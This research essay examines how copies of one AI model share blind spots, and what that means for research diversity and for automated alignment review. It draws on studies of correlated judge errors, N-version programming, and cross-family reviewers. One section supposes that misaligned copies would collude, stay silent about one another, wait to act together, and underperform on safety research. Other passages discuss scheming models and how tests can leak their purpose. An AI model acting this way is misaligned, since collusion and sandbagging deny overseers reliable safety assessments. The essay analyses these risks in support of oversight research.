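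Company resources strengthen these effects. Large companies have the data and computing power that deep learning needs, and they release free software that makes their methods easier to adopt. About 60% of the company papers in Klinger and colleagues' data also had university authors. Companies racing each other also have reason to choose whatever will produce results soonest. Anyone who keeps working on an alternative must supply all the money and effort, even though everyone shares the benefit if it succeeds.

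**Imitation** can narrow research even without these pressures. Huang (2026) notes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that a few methods, including the Transformer and large-scale pretraining, have reshaped the whole field. Researchers who learn from the same successes may overlook the same alternatives. *Alien Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cognitive availability" for how likely an idea is to occur to a typical researcher.

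### When concentration makes sense

Researchers may also have crowded into deep learning because it works. Hooker accepted in 2020 that specialised hardware makes sense if future breakthroughs will come from giving neural networks more data and computing power, but doubted that this scaling could continue for long. Neural networks have since written compilers and proved theorems, so the companies that invested in the hardware have done well.

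Variety is not always useful. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some variety may come from inertia, or from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use the best methods. Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and develop practical solutions. A successful method can also open up new subjects, as deep learning did after 2012.

In Kitcher's model of ten workers and two methods, putting everyone on one method does little harm if that method is very likely to be right. If method A has a 99% chance of being right, the best plan puts eight workers on A and two on B and succeeds 99.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% if everyone uses A. When A's chance was 60%, putting everyone on it lowered the chance of success by 37 percentage points. So the case for concentration depends on how sure researchers can be that the leading method will keep working.

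Neural networks are a reason for caution, because for decades most AI researchers preferred systems built on logic and rules. But this is one success chosen with hindsight, and none of these studies counts the minority approaches that researchers were right to abandon.

Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on one method can be efficient. They are concerned with whether a field keeps enough variety to produce that method's successor, which it could do even while most researchers work on the current one.

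### What copies would inherit

Models learn about AI research largely from this literature. In Klinger and colleagues' collection, 94% of the AI papers appeared after 2012, so a model trained on it would see relatively little earlier work. Copies of a model may narrow research further, since most direct comparisons of AI ideas with human papers found the AI ideas less varied.

Some causes of crowding among human researchers do not apply to copies, which do not need publications or promotions. But they would use the same chips as human researchers and often try to beat the same benchmarks. If they can write software cheaply, they could make unusual methods easier to test, although they would still have to wait years for chips that suit those methods.

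These studies describe whole fields, and none measured a laboratory staffed by copies. A company would replace a particular team, and if that team already spent its time improving Transformers, using copies instead might lose little variety. The loss to the field could be greater. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may help to keep AI research varied. If those universities also relied on copies of the same few models, the field could lose methods that no single company would have missed.

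## Do copies miss the same errors in alignment research?

A research group that overlooks a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system believing it is safe, which is worse than missing out on a good method. A search can succeed with one good idea, however many bad ones come with it, but one serious flaw that every reviewer misses can ruin a safety argument. Missed flaws are also harder to notice. People can usually tell that a search has failed because nothing works, but reviewers who miss a flaw approve the work just as they would if it were sound.

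Suppose five reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in a body of research. If they miss flaws independently, all five miss 0.2^5 of them, or about 0.03%. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, 10% of flaws are invisible to every copy, and each copy misses about 11% of the remaining flaws at random. Each copy still misses 20% in total, but all five now miss about 10%.

| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, if 10% are invisible to every copy |
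|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 10% |

A second copy is useful, but the next 98 find almost no further errors. If a safety argument has ten serious flaws, and each has an independent 10% chance of being invisible to the model, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go undetected no matter how many copies check the argument.

In this example, the correlation between two copies' misses is 0.44. Researchers have measured correlations about that high even between models from different companies.

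### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to these questions 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models with no obvious connection. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link.

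Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced one called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions agree 65% of the time, because they are both right on 64% of the questions and make the same mistake on a little over 1%. If two real models with this accuracy agree 75% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.28.

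Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

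Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The extreme case is a copy judging another copy's work.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a general test, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60.

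Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When judges are marked wrong only 8% of the time, mistakes in 4% of the key could account for most of the cases in which two judges are both marked wrong. According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the general test was a version of RewardBench whose key comes partly from language models. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation barely changed when they adjusted for each pair's difficulty, but that adjustment would not remove errors in the key.

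Kohli used questions with more reliable answers, each chosen by most of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

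Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones, depending on the dataset, according to the formula for the effective number of opinions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports about the same result, 2.0 to 2.2, for 32 models. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison favours people because the right answer was defined as what most people said.

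Models seem to share fewer errors on some longer tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models from different companies check agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as required. But overlap is not the same as correlation. If overlap means the share of two checkers' errors that both made, independent checkers that are each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%. Whether a low figure shows independence therefore depends on how often the checkers are wrong.

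These studies compared different models. Copies of one model probably share more of their errors, as Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest, but they do not share all of them. Anthropic found that a model's errors became less consistent between runs the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Copies that each spend a day on a long safety argument may therefore notice different problems.

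### Ten papers that share an assumption

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The researchers argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

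Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model, has no such test, and experts may disagree about the answer. Human judgment is also systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks because researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how far the results apply.

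Errors can enter in two places, and the first is a single piece of research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. If the habit came from training, every copy would have it, and a hundred separate experiments might all contain the same leak.

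Errors can also arise when someone combines results that are each reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

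0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times as high, even though none of the papers contains an error in its own experiment. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would not bring it below 5%.

Human researchers can share mistaken theories too. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that whole fields can be wrong, and that science usually recovers because later experiments expose the mistake. They fear that alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the experiment that exposes their mistake could be the release of a misaligned model.

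They expect the problem to be worse with AI researchers, partly because copies share weights and training, and partly because the copies can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. They don't estimate how much worse. That would depend on how independent the human researchers were, and alignment is a small field where many people have read the same work.

### Judging research proposals

Choosing which research to do also requires fuzzy judgments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, and almost all the models scored within two standard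 deviations of it.

Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test cannot rank these models reliably. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work. The experts' estimated agreement with each other was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only confident judgments made after discussion, and to 77% when they also kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.

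If a company lets a hundred copies of a model vote on its safety projects and the model's preferences are close to random, the vote will mostly repeat those preferences. It might be nearly unanimous, which would make a poor choice look well supported.

### A fault in every copy

AI safety researchers have argued since 2020 that nearly identical systems will tend to be either all aligned or all misaligned. Training an advanced model costs so much more than running it that most organisations would use copies of an existing one. Competitors would probably imitate whatever method had worked, and developers would use the first advanced system to help build the next. A fault in the first system's motives could therefore spread to nearly all advanced systems.

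If every copy had the same bad goal, none would have a reason to report the others, as in the firm Patel describes. The copies might also all behave well until they could succeed by acting together, so none would act too soon and give people an early warning. If training left a model with a tendency to put less effort into safety research, having another copy redo the work would not help.

One objection is that copies need not stay alike. Companies train models further for different jobs, which could change their aims as well as their skills. A model may also be deceptive before it is skilled enough to hide its deception, and ordinary testing could then catch it.

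Sameness also has an advantage here, because researchers who catch one copy deceiving them learn something about all the copies, whereas they would learn little about the rest of a staff by catching one dishonest employee. This advantage holds only if the copies behave the same way during testing as they do at work.

### Running the code and proving theorems

The best way to break the correlation is to use a check that does not depend on any model's opinion, such as running a program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program to find out whether their programs would fail on different inputs. Many failed on the same ones. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

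The agents produced 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests. The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

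Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a group of three that decided by majority failed on 131. Much of this difference came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

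The million tests found these faults because the researchers had a reference program that gave the right answers. The 200 initial tests were not enough, since a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests. Running code therefore breaks the correlation only where someone knows what the result should be and runs enough tests to trigger the rare failures.

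A formal proof can cover every input at once. A small, well-tested program checks each step and rejects invalid ones, whoever wrote them. Shared blind spots therefore hardly affect whether the proved statement is correct, but they can affect which statement the copies choose to prove. For example, copies could write a specification that describes the wrong circle, then prove that a program follows it. "This model will not deceive its users" is also much harder to state precisely than a fact about circles.

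### Tests the copies did not design

Held-out tests, which researchers do not use while developing a method, can expose a result that looks better than it is. The audits by Chen and colleagues did this for a sycophancy method that had scored well. Held-out tests protect best when people or a different model design them, because copies of one model that write both the development tests and the held-out tests may leave the same behaviour out of both.

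*JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of models that judge factual claims without seeing any source and can all miss the same false statement. It proposes a way to identify approvals that are likely to be shared mistakes and check them against evidence. This requires fewer checks than verifying every claim, but it works only for claims that available documents or data can settle, and few documents can settle what an experiment on today's models implies about later ones.

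### Reviewers from other model families

A company could also use another company's model as a reviewer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, so checking by a model from a different family usually helped more than self-checking. Stronger models were worse at checking their own work but better at checking work from other families.

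The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured suggest how much such a reviewer might catch. Suppose one judge picks the worse of two answers 8% of the time. A second judge compares the same pairs, and people examine every case where the two disagree. The table compares three possible second judges. The first is hypothetical, and the other two have roughly the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues reported for leading models and small open ones.

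| Second judge | First judge's errors that it catches | Pairs that people must examine | Examined pairs on which the first judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 92% | 15% | 50% |
| Leading model from another company | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Small open model | 55% | 35% | 13% |

The leading model catches fewer than half of the errors, while a coin toss would catch 50%. The small model catches more, but mainly because it disagrees so often. Small models are therefore useful as reviewers only if people have time to deal with many false alarms, or if the company has another way to sort them.

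The best voting group depends on the task. On the general test, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety pairs, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%, a difference of only ten pairs.

Li and colleagues found that choosing panel members carefully can avoid this trade-off. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less accurate ones. This raised the panels' effective size, measured by how varied their errors were, by 25 to 56%, and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain came from removing strong models that duplicated each other. To choose members this way, a company needs questions with trusted answers, which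 are hard to get for fuzzy research judgments.

Even a different kind of system may not be independent enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster judging systems called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made confidently. Shared training data could explain this, but so could a scoring convention that was missing from the instructions, so that no automated judge would have applied it.

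### People

Human reviewers probably reduce the correlation between errors more than another model does, because people learned to judge research differently from models. Kohli's estimates give some support for this, although they concern simple questions about sentences. In *TASTE*, human researchers also agreed with each other about proposals more often than any model agreed with them.

However, human reviewers are not an independent check on a model trained to get human approval. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and human raters notice 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model is much better, but the ten that remain are the ones the raters missed. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and expect it to make errors in AI research harder for human reviewers to find than errors in human research. Reviewers who had no part in the training might notice some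 of the remaining mistakes, but only if their blind spots differ from the raters'.

A thousand copies could also produce more papers in a day than a safety team could read in a year, so people would have to rely on copies to choose what they read. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement between agents on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign. People would then review some cases that a search for disagreements would miss.

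Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check thoroughly. A second agent would test the new studies by using them to predict the conclusions of the original papers. People would have fewer correlated results to combine. But if the original papers all rest on a false assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions perfectly will contain that assumption too.
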